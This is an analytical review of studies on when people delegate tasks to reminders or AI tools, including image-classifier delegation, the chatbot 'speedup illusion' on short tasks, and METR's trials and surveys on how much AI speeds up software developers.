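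*Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) models this idea mathematically. Memory has limited room, so keeping one thing in mind leaves less room for others. Setting a reminder takes a small movement, but a person can set an almost unlimited number of them. The best strategy depends on how the memory space and effort required compare with the value of remembering.

If saving effort matters as well as points, choosing a reminder that loses points is not always a mistake. A player may reasonably give up 0.15 points per circle to avoid a tiring memory exercise. The task can therefore show that people use more reminders than would maximize their score, but not, by itself, that they are over-delegating.

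People can also misjudge how much effort a method takes. Boldt and Gilbert describe an experiment by Dunn and Risko (2016) in which people read text that was sometimes tilted and could tilt their heads instead of rotating the words mentally. They tilted their heads more in the condition that seemed harder to them, which was not necessarily the objectively harder one. So people who want to save effort can choose the wrong method if they misjudge which one takes less.

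A dislike of risk may also contribute. A player who remembers 60% of the circles earns either 10 points or nothing for each, while a reminder worth 6 points earns almost exactly 6 every time. The averages are the same, but many people prefer the safer option. Fröscher and colleagues tested this by describing the same choice to some players as a way to avoid losing points rather than gain them, because people tend to take more risks to avoid losses. These players relied more on memory and came closer to the best strategy. In a second experiment, underconfident players had a larger reminder bias under both descriptions, so dislike of risk seems to add to the effect of confidence rather than replace it.

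*The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* suggests two more causes: people may not want errors to make them look stupid, and they may find the arithmetic difficult. Poor arithmetic would explain why people choose badly, but not why they mostly err towards reminders.

### People who set fewer reminders

Boldt and colleagues focused mainly on compulsivity, a set of traits found in several conditions, including obsessive-compulsive disorder, addiction and eating disorders. They expected more compulsive people to set more reminders, as a way of checking on themselves, but these people had a lower reminder bias. They were also more confident in their memory relative to how well they did. This overconfidence explained only part of the link between compulsivity and reminder bias. Boldt and colleagues suggest that perfectionism might explain some of the rest,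 if people feel they ought to remember everything unaided.

They conclude that compulsive people risk having too little support for their memory. But the effect was small. The average reminder bias was 0.52, and someone one standard deviation more compulsive than average would have a bias about 0.35 points lower. That person would still use slightly too many reminders, but would be closer to the best strategy than most people. The participants also came from the general population, so the result may not apply to patients.

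Studies of older adults also show that the number of reminders people set is a poor guide to whether they set too many or too few. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, older adults set more reminders than younger adults but showed no significant bias either way, because their memory for the task was worse and they needed the help. In another, people aged 65 to 84 overrated their memory, set only slightly more reminders than people under 31, and still did worse when reminders were available.

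In daily life, where reminders carry a much smaller penalty than in the game, using too few is probably a worse mistake than using too many. In the 2020 study, people forgot about 45% of the special circles when they relied on memory and 5% when they used reminders. If a phone reminder takes ten seconds to set and reduces the chance of forgetting by 40 percentage points, it saves time on average whenever forgetting would waste more than 25 seconds. People usually remember better in everyday life than in a game designed to overload memory, but even a reminder that only cut the risk from 5% to 1% would be worth setting if forgetting would waste more than about four minutes. These estimates don't include the interruptions from reminders, which add up for someone who sets them for everything.

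### People who delegated badly to a better classifier

Unlike a reminder, an algorithm can do the whole task for someone. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) studied how well people decide which tasks to give an algorithm. Participants sorted 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten categories each time, and earned five cents for each correct answer. Some could press a button to give a photograph to an AI system. They knew the system's overall accuracy but did not see its answers.

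The researchers also tested the reverse, with the AI delegating to people. It gave each of its answers a score that worked like a probability of being right, and passed the photograph to a person if that score was lower than people's average accuracy.

| Who classified the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
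| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate did only slightly better than those who worked alone, and that difference could be due to chance. They did worse than the AI on its own and would have earned more by delegating every photograph. Because people and the AI had different strengths, a perfect division of the work between them would have produced 89.9% correct answers, and the AI's simple rule came close to that.

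In a second study, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. In the group that could delegate freely, people were right on 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the photographs they kept at certainty levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, so they should probably have delegated every photograph they rated below 4, but they delegated only 13% of the photographs. In another group, the software automatically delegated every photograph rated below 4, which was about 34% of them.

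However, this raised accuracy only from 74.8% to 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor result to people being unable to tell which hard photographs they could classify. For photographs that at least 70% of people got right, certainty rose with accuracy. For harder photographs, certainty had no clear relationship to accuracy, so people felt about equally certain whether few or most people could classify the photograph.

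Misjudging one's own ability may be only part of the explanation. If people had been right on 87% of the photographs they kept, and the AI on 77% of those it received, the automatic rule would have produced about 84% correct answers. Fügener and colleagues suspect that it didn't partly because people claimed to be certain in order to keep a photograph. Another reason may be that the AI also did worse on photographs that people found hard. Someone deciding what to delegate needs to know how accurate the tool is on the tasks they would give it, which can differ from its average accuracy.

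The study measured accuracy, and recorded time only for the session as a whole. But taking time into account makes the lack of delegation look worse. Sessions in the first study lasted an average of 58 minutes. Someone who delegated all 100 photographs could have finished in a few minutes and earned $3.85 for correct answers, while participants who could delegate earned about $3.70 on average. A wish to avoid effort doesn't easily explain this. The participants were paid online workers, so perhaps they thought the researchers wanted them to do the work, or preferred it to pressing the same button 100 times.

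The AI in this study, a version of Google's GoogLeNet, was among the best image classifiers of its time but is now old. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later study of the same question, still describes people as often delegating too rarely or delegating the wrong tasks.

### Algorithm aversion

People might also delegate too little because they distrust algorithms. The best-known evidence for this comes from Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). According to Fügener and colleagues, the experiments found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes in a prediction task lost more confidence in it than in a human who made mistakes in the same task, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues called this *algorithm aversion*.

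The experiments didn't show a general dislike of algorithms, despite the name "algorithm aversion". Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people in several prediction tasks, and called this *algorithm appreciation*. The two results are compatible, because people may begin by expecting an algorithm to be good and then react strongly when they see it fail.

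People don't always react to errors this way. Fügener and colleagues repeated their experiment with 289 people and showed about half of them the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. These people saw the AI make many mistakes but delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 12.0% among people who received no feedback. The people who bid to use an AI drawing tool also reduced their bids only modestly after watching it fail more often. Neither experiment compared an AI with a human who made the same mistakes, so the results don't directly contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues. But they suggest that seeing errors is not enough to make people abandon a tool.

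*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and that they resist medical AI partly because they fear it won't account for what is unusual about them. This reluctance can be reasonable. Someone who has relevant information that the algorithm lacks may be right to overrule it, even if it is more accurate on average.

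### What decides the direction

People delegate too much when they underrate themselves or overrate the tool, and too little when they make the opposite errors. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes the same pattern and gives low confidence in one's own ability as a possible cause of over-delegation.

Researchers disagree about whether delegating to an AI depends more on people's confidence in the AI or in themselves. Biswas and colleagues recorded 7,200 decisions about whether to accept an AI's answer or work independently, and found that people decided mainly by how accurate they thought the AI was. People who were confident in themselves delegated less than others with the same opinion of the AI, but this effect was weaker. However, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that self-confidence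 may matter more.

People's choices probably depend more on their view of themselves when a tool is familiar and dependable, and more on their view of the tool when it is new. In the reminder game, players know that reminders almost always work, so they mainly have to guess how good their memory is. The AI that Biswas and colleagues used was more accurate at some tasks than at others, so their participants had much more to be uncertain about and more room to disagree about the AI.

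Knowing both well seems to help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 23 experts who teamed up with AI agents in a question-answering competition. The experts failed to use correct AI suggestions 3.9% of the time when they could have, and followed misleading ones 1.7% of the time. The experts and agents did better together than either did alone, which was not true of the people sorting photographs. The study measured correct answers, so its results don't show whether the experts' choices saved time or took more of it.

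Using a tool can also affect the beliefs that lead people to use it. *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) reports that handing mental work to an AI makes people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Habit may then keep them using the AI. In one reminder experiment, researchers made some people use reminders and others rely on memory, then let everyone choose. People tended to stay with the method they had been using, so those who use a tool too much or too little could keep doing so.

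Incentives affect delegation by changing what people are trying to achieve. Paying for points made people use fewer reminders, but in a job that pays for finished work, saving time may be worth a few errors. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults how much they would want an AI agent to do in 45 situations at work and in daily life. People wanted to hand over more when they trusted the agent and expected to save money, and less when they thought they would lose the fulfilment of doing the task themselves. The survey measured what people said they wanted, not what they did, but it suggests another reason why keeping a task isn't always a mistake. Someone may plan their own holiday because they enjoy it, even if they know an AI could do it faster.

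## Do people overestimate what AI saves on short everyday tasks?

In the few experiments that have measured both expected and actual time savings, people expected AI to save much more time on short tasks than it did. In the largest, people expected a chatbot to save them 56 seconds on average on jobs such as adding numbers or writing a thank-you message, but it saved about 8. They knew roughly how long they would take alone, but badly underestimated how long they would take with the chatbot. It is less clear that this mistake makes people use chatbots too much. They often preferred to work alone even when they expected AI to be faster, and the chatbot did make the tasks feel easier.

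### How the experiments worked

Most of the evidence comes from two papers that Yu and colleagues released in May 2026. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three studies with a total of 2,691 participants, and *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* reports a separate study with 1,237. The participants were US adults who take part in online studies for pay.

The researchers wrote easy and difficult versions of 12 kinds of task, drawing on a classification of what people use AI for. The tasks involved getting information, processing a text, following a procedure or writing something. One easy task was to add 27 and 56, and the difficult version was to add seven numbers. Even the difficult versions take less than five minutes by hand.

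In the main experiment of the larger paper, 600 people read the tasks and predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take. A second sample of 1,001 people, including 307 from the first, did four tasks each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or to use GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, through a chat window on the same page. A hidden timer ran during each task, and people rated their effort afterwards on the five NASA-TLX questions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

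| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with the chatbot | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saving | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with the chatbot | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saving | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People overestimated the time saving by 48 seconds, and 43 of those came from underestimating how long they took with AI. (The paper reverses this inequality at one point, but its data clearly show an underestimate.) The measured saving of 7.5 seconds is small enough that it could be due to chance.

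The smaller study found the same pattern. People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds. They underestimated their time with AI by 57.8 seconds, but their average prediction for working alone was within three seconds of the actual time.

Individuals may still have misjudged their own time. In both studies, people overestimated how long the writing tasks would take them alone, by 22 and 24 seconds. In the smaller study, they also underestimated the text-processing tasks by 29 seconds. These errors largely cancelled out in the average. The researchers compared only group averages, so the experiments can't show how far off any one person was.

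A few very slow participants could also explain the gap, but only if very slow times were much more common with the chatbot. People may have predicted a typical time, while the slow participants raised the measured average, as slow drives did for the commuter in the first section. But slow participants should have raised the average for working alone too, and those predictions were about right.

### Where the time went

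People spent very little of the assisted time waiting for the model, which took an average of 2.9 seconds to answer in the smaller study. In the main experiment, they spent 48.7 seconds on prompting and 37.6 on reading and using the answer. Prompting alone took longer than the 43.3 seconds they had expected the whole task to take.

"Prompting" probably covers more than typing. In the smaller study, Yu and colleagues measured it from the chat's first message to the participant's last prompt, which seems to include the time people spent reading the task and deciding what to ask. But people who worked alone had to read the task too, and the predictions allowed enough time for that. People seem to have left the work of dealing with the chatbot out of their predictions.

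People copied 41% of their chatbot prompts straight from the instructions. Those who did this took 66 seconds per task, compared with 102 for those who wrote their own prompts, and the average time for people working alone fell between the two. People chose their own method, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much of a hurry they were in. In the smaller study, people copied only 18.5% of prompts, and copying did not make them significantly faster.

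Some participants clearly didn't need the help. One who was asked to name an Olympic medalist typed "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?" The experiment required everyone in the AI group to send at least one prompt before moving on, even if they already had an answer and could have just written it down. This rule probably made AI look slower than it would be for people who use it only when they want to.

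Reading the AI's answer can also take up most of the time. The smaller study included a logic problem on which people expected AI to save them more than two minutes. Using it instead made them 111 seconds slower, because GPT-4o wrote long answers that they struggled to follow. One participant complained that the reply was "getting a bit abstruse". People had to understand the answer before they could judge it, and that was harder than the original problem.

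### Short answers and long ones

On the easy versions of the tasks, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with the chatbot. The prediction errors that Yu and colleagues report for these tasks imply that people had expected the chatbot to save about 38 seconds, so someone who cared only about time would have wrongly chosen the chatbot. On the difficult versions, the overall averages imply that the chatbot saved around 25 seconds, close to the 26 that the smaller study measured. People overestimated this saving too, but the error wouldn't have changed their choice.

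The smaller study found no significant slowdown on easy tasks, so the 10-second slowdown is less certain than the general finding that AI saves little or no time on such tasks.

The chatbot made six of the 24 tasks significantly faster and five significantly slower. The table shows ten of these.

| Task | Effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Write a five-sentence product review | 89 s faster |
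| Rewrite a long text more clearly | 81 s faster |
| Give five other words for "enjoy" | 57 s faster |
| Summarize 200 words | 37 s faster |
| Add seven numbers | 31 s faster |
| Summarize 50 words | 23 s faster |
| Justify a choice in a long moral dilemma | 22 s slower |
| Name one Olympic medalist | 31 s slower |
| Name the colour that white and black make | 35 s slower |
| Name the colour that six colours make | 41 s slower |

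AI saved the most time when the answer was long or took several steps to work out. It wasted time when the answer was a word or two, because typing the question took longer than typing the answer. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the results, since the task that AI slowed down most was a difficult version. The length of the answer and the number of steps may be a fairly practical guide to when AI saves time on short tasks, but ten tasks are too few to establish this.

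These times exclude wrong or careless answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people using AI. If the same difference in error rates held on the easy tasks, using the chatbot would add 10 seconds per task but prevent about one bad answer every 41 tasks. By Lijo's break-even rule, it would be worth using if a bad answer took more than about seven minutes to fix. A badly worded review of a water bottle wouldn't take that long to fix, but a wrong sum on an invoice easily could.

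### Does AI make short tasks feel easier?

People correctly predicted how much effort they would need with the chatbot but overestimated how much they would need alone. This offloading illusion is much milder than the speedup illusion. The predicted effort saving was about one and a half times the measured saving, compared with more than seven times for the time saving. The chatbot did reduce effort, by 0.62 points in the main experiment and 0.61 in the smaller study.

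The prediction for effort with AI was accurate overall, but it also contained errors that cancelled out. Using the chatbot was 0.18 points more mentally demanding than people expected, but it left them 0.20 points less insecure and stressed than they expected.

The larger paper's other two studies seem to contradict this. When people could choose whether to use the chatbot, those who used it reported more effort than those who didn't.

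| | Effort alone | Effort with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned the method | 2.36 | 1.74 |
| People chose the method | 1.99 | 2.11 |

The most likely explanation is that people used the chatbot when they found a task hard. Someone who can't think of another word for "enjoy" asks for help and reports a fair amount of effort, while someone who immediately thinks of "like" doesn't ask and reports almost none. That would raise the average effort reported with the chatbot and lower the average without it, even if the chatbot helped everyone who used it. One participant wrote that the second task "took more effort, therefore I chose to use AI."

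Random assignment avoids this problem, so the first row is the better evidence of how AI affects effort. Yu and colleagues conclude that people often use AI when it saves neither time nor effort, but their conclusion about effort depends on the second row. Their finding that people who chose AI were no faster than those who didn't has the same problem, because some of the people who chose AI might have taken even longer without it.

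If AI does make short tasks easier, a 10-second delay on the easy ones may be a price worth paying.

### Why people expect so much from AI

People expect AI to save them more time than a human helper would. The researchers asked some of the people making predictions to imagine help from another participant, described as highly intelligent. This group expected to save 11 seconds, compared with 56 for AI. Nobody measured how long the tasks would take with such a helper, so these predictions could be wrong too.

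Just labeling a feature as AI can raise people's expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people clicked back and forth between two targets, sometimes with a supposed AI feature that didn't exist. They expected to do better with the feature, but they didn't.

In the smaller paper, Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse effort with time. Writing a prompt and waiting for a reply takes little thought, so it may seem quick. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Across the tasks people completed, time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26). If people had learned the illusion from how effortless AI feels, frequent users would probably have been more prone to it, but they were not.

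A simpler possibility is that people picture the chatbot answering and forget the time they spend writing the prompt and reading the answer. This resembles the planning fallacy, and it fits the finding that prompting alone took longer than people had predicted for the whole task. It would also explain why they judged their time without AI well, since they have added numbers and written thank-you messages many times. Neither paper tested this explanation, for example by asking people to predict prompting and reading time separately.

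### How often people used the chatbot

Another study in the larger paper gave 498 people four tasks each and let them decide whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of the tasks, while the people making predictions had said they would prefer AI for 33%. The gap was larger on easy tasks, where 20% preferred AI and 38% used it. Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who got that task used it. About 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

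Yu and colleagues take this to mean that people underestimate how much they use AI. But people were asked how they would *prefer* to do each task, which isn't quite a prediction of what they would do. Those who did the tasks had a chat window right below the answer box and may have worried about making mistakes. One participant in a later study said, "I used AI because it was there." Others were curious about its answer or wanted to check their own, and a single prompt for any reason counted as using AI. The gap shows that people use AI more when it is in front of them than others say they would want to, but it is weaker evidence that people misjudge their own habits.

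The stated preferences are another reason to doubt that the speedup illusion affects choices much. The people making predictions expected AI to cut their time by more than half, yet they preferred to work alone on two-thirds of the tasks. That share rose to 80% on the easy tasks, where AI would have slowed them down. Something other than time must have mattered to them, such as thinking for themselves or not trusting the answer.

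Differences between people also suggest that large expected time savings are not the main reason for using AI. People who dislike thinking expected AI to save more time but did not use it more, while people with a favourable view of AI used it more without expecting it to save more time.

Some evidence points the other way. In the final study of the larger paper, people who thought working alone was faster were less likely to use AI, and both users and non-users often said they had chosen the quicker method. But people gave these answers after making their choices, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

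### Does using AI lead to more use?

That final study tested whether experience with the chatbot corrects people's expectations. The researchers told some of the 592 participants to do two tasks with the chatbot and others to do two tasks alone, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and chose whether to use AI.

People who started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who started alone. Those who started alone used it about as often as the control group, so the difference arose because starting with the chatbot raised later use, not because unaided practice lowered it. Because the researchers assigned the starting method at random, this is good evidence that using AI makes people more likely to use it again a few minutes later.

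It is less clear that AI use made participants worse at judging time. When the researchers asked at the end whether it was faster to do the tasks alone, participants generally agreed, which was correct. Those who had started with the chatbot agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The scale measured how strongly people held a mostly correct belief, so it doesn't show by how many seconds anyone overestimated the saving. The people who had started with AI had also used it more in the second part of the study, so they had more recent choices to defend when they answered.

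Inertia could explain the higher use without any change in beliefs. One person carried on with AI because "I was already using the chatbot", and players in the reminder experiment also tended to keep the method they had been using. People told to use the chatbot may also have thought the researchers wanted them to use it. Yu and colleagues accept that inertia is a possible cause. They warn of a feedback loop in which using AI distorts people's judgement, which leads them to use it more. The loop is still a hypothesis, because they measured behaviour only minutes later.

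Brief AI use may also affect how people work afterwards. According to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had asked an AI for direct answers later did worse than people who had not used it on problems they had to solve alone, and gave up on more of them. The groups had performed similarly beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways that explain some of the gap. If AI use reduces persistence, it could make the next task seem slower and harder to do alone, giving people another reason to delegate it.

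### Would newer tools save more?

Nobody outside the team seems to have repeated these experiments, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A better model would probably help with the logic problem, where a short, clear answer would have saved a lot of reading. It would help less with naming a colour, because GPT-4o could already do that in seconds. To save time on such tasks, a tool would have to make asking quicker, for example by reading the page itself or taking spoken requests.

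Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, tested a tool that comes closer to this. They built a website for managing posts and users, with an assistant that could make changes itself. The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer and faster Google model. The 73 students did 16 short tasks, such as deleting a post or creating a user. One group had no assistant, another could use it freely, and a third was told to use it as much as possible.

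| | Average time per task | Average clicks per task |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 48.2 s | 10.0 |
| Assistant optional | 51.9 s | 8.1 |
| Told to rely on the assistant | 46.6 s | 5.7 |

The assistant saved clicks but not a measurable amount of time, similar to the result with GPT-4o. But even the students who had been told to rely on it often did the tasks by hand, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long a task takes when the assistant does it. With 73 people, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest saving. Dizon and colleagues did not ask for predictions or effort ratings, so their results can't show whether the speedup illusion persists with newer tools.

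Results from longer work may not carry over to tasks this short. METR (2026) had earlier found that AI slowed experienced software developers down, but it thinks newer tools probably do more to speed them up. However, a programming task can take hours, so a minute spent writing a prompt hardly matters. On a one-minute task, that minute uses up all the time the tool could save.

Evidence from people's homes is harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Blank, Schubert and Zhang, who studied the browsing histories of more than 200,000 US households before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT did not seem to change how long people spent online on productive household tasks, such as making bookings. They may have saved no time, or they may have finished each task faster and done more of them. We can't tell which from browsing records, because they don't show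 how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

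## Do professionals misjudge what AI saves on real work?

In early 2025, experienced software developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by about a quarter, but it made the tasks take about a fifth longer. Current tools probably save developers time, though nobody has a good measurement of how much. People still tend to report larger savings than researchers measure, partly because the reports and the measurements are about different things. There is hardly any evidence on whether professionals now delegate too little.

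### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

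The predictions came before the coin flip, so they couldn't depend on its result. Defining the tasks in advance also avoided a weakness of studies that count lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without saving any time, for example by writing longer code or making it easy to split one job into several.

When they could use AI, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. They recorded their own working times, and most also recorded their screens.

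| | Effect of allowing AI on time |
|---|---|
| Developers' predictions before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% less |
| Predictions by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Predictions by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected AI to save them 24 minutes, but it added 19. The experts' predictions were even less accurate, although they had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for an accurate prediction.

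The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2% to 39% more time. Tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average in the raw data, but random assignment had by chance put slightly longer tasks in the AI group, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for the developers' predictions of how long each task would take without AI. Even the low end of the interval, a 2% slowdown, is far from a 24% saving.

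### Good at ranking tasks, wrong about the tool

The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 on tasks where they could use AI and 0.59 on the others, so the predictions could have been useful for planning a week's work.

They were much less useful for deciding whether to use AI, because a time saving is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that one task will take her 60 minutes by hand and another 120. If she expects AI to cut both times by 24%, she will predict 46 and 91 minutes with it. If AI actually adds 19%, the tasks will take 71 and 143 minutes. She will be right about which task takes longer with AI, and by what ratio, but she will choose the slower method for both.

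It is more surprising that the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. They probably had too little evidence to correct themselves. On average, each did eight or nine tasks with AI allowed and about seven without, and never the same task both ways. Tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference would have been hard to notice. Their final estimate also covered the whole study, so they had to recall a month or more of work and imagine how long half of it would have taken without AI.

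### Did the developers use AI too much?

The coin flip decided only whether the developers were allowed to use AI, and they chose not to use it in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with suitable recordings. If they had cared only about time and had judged correctly when AI would help, allowing it could not have slowed them down on average. The slowdown therefore suggests that they delegated too much to AI. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI as one of the likely causes of the slowdown.

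Other motives could explain some of the AI use. Several developers said they used AI more than was productive because they were in an experiment about it. Some also found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Becker and colleagues doubt that so many would have continued only because they misjudged the time. Some may have knowingly given up speed for ease, but their estimates suggest that most thought AI was also saving them time.

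The developers might also have done more work on a task when they used AI, such as writing extra tests. They wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to the tasks' predicted length, though this could be due to chance. However, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

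Much of the slowdown probably came from the AI's unreliability. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and every developer reported having to modify its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and started again by hand. On the tasks with usable recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and were idle slightly more than when they worked without AI.

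The developers were so familiar with their projects that AI could save them little time. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line supported an old version. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they knew well. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours when he used an unfamiliar feature of Git, the version-control system. So the results don't show that AI slowed down developers who were starting new projects or working in code they had never seen, even in early 2025.

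### The later experiment

The 2025 result is also out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. These included agents such as Claude Code, which can work through a programming task with little help. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks.

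| Developers | Effect of allowing AI on time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group. But neither extends close to 19% more time. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates, because the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest savings were missing.

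More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that he thought would take him two hours with AI and 20 without. Some also left unfinished the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

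Leaving a few tasks out of a study can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. If she submits only the nine, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI would reduce her work from 38 hours to about 19.

Some recorded times were also unreliable because developers worked on other things while an agent was running. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

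### Can developers tell which tasks AI will speed up?

The argument that selection hides a larger saving depends on the developers having some ability to predict what AI would save. They held back tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot, but developers in the first trial had been wrong about what AI would save. If their expectations were unrelated to the true savings, leaving those tasks out would not have changed the measured saving.

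*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to check whether AI saved more time on tasks where developers expected it to save more. AI saved an estimated 6% of the time across all tasks, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developers may therefore have had some idea of where AI would help most, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average saving.

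The evidence is weak, though. TFD gives no margin of error and chose the one-hour threshold after trying other ways of dividing the tasks, partly because that threshold produced a larger difference. Only long tasks can have a predicted saving of an hour, so the result might just mean that AI helped more with long tasks.

The developers seem to have overestimated the savings even where they chose well. A 12% saving comes to an hour only if the task takes more than eight hours by hand. Unless most of these tasks were that long, the actual savings fell short of the predictions. Some of that shortfall could come from the optimizer's curse rather than a general bias towards AI.

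TFD also made a rough correction for the missing work. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones were near the top of the range in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but the estimate could still be too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that took two hours instead of 20.

### Reported speed and reported value

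Surveys produce much larger numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *value* they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

The gain in speed from AI can exceed the gain in value because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might have a chatbot build an interactive chart of her data, which takes an hour instead of ten. She may report that AI made her ten times as fast. But if she would never have spent ten hours on the chart, AI has added an hour of work to her week, and the value she gained depends on how useful the chart is. METR therefore expects people's answers about speed to overstate the gain in value.

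The answers about value may be too high as well. METR looked closely at seven people who said, on two or more questions, that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey also relied on volunteers, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so people enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer.

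Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results can be true, because the survey covered different people and asked about value, while the trial measured time. As far as METR knows, that trial is the only study to have compared people's own estimates with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, so it is hard to say how much respondents to a typical survey exaggerate.

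The way a survey asks the question can also make a big difference. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), technical staff who used coding agents reported saving a median of nine hours a week. For someone who works 40 hours, that means doing work that would have taken 49, a time saving of about 18%. Being three times as fast at everything would save 80 hours. The two answers are compatible only if people are thinking of a small part of their week. For example, someone who spends 4.5 hours on tasks that would have taken 13.5 is three times as fast on those tasks and saves nine hours.

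The nine-hour figure also counts only the time that people's own tools saved or lost them. But 55% of those who answered another question said they had to deal with material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which they estimated took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Much of the work respondents did with agents was outside their usual tasks, including jobs they would otherwise have put off, so some of the "saved" hours were hours they would never have worked.

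Reported savings don't always rise as tools improve. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Developers may have become more realistic, or may have started counting the time they spend correcting AI's work. They may also have forgotten how long the work used to take, and so no longer notice the saving. The drop could also be due to a change in who answered.

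Outside software, researchers have mostly asked about savings without measuring them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them complete research tasks faster. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. The study didn't measure how long those follow-ups took or how long the work would have taken without AI.

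### Why other trials found savings

METR's first trial is unusual in finding a slowdown. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same programming task for *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). Those with AI finished about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. The tools were older than the ones in METR's trial, so better AI can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the Google engineers had never seen the code they had to change, while METR's developers knew theirs very well. Unfamiliar code takes longer to change without help, so AI can save more time.

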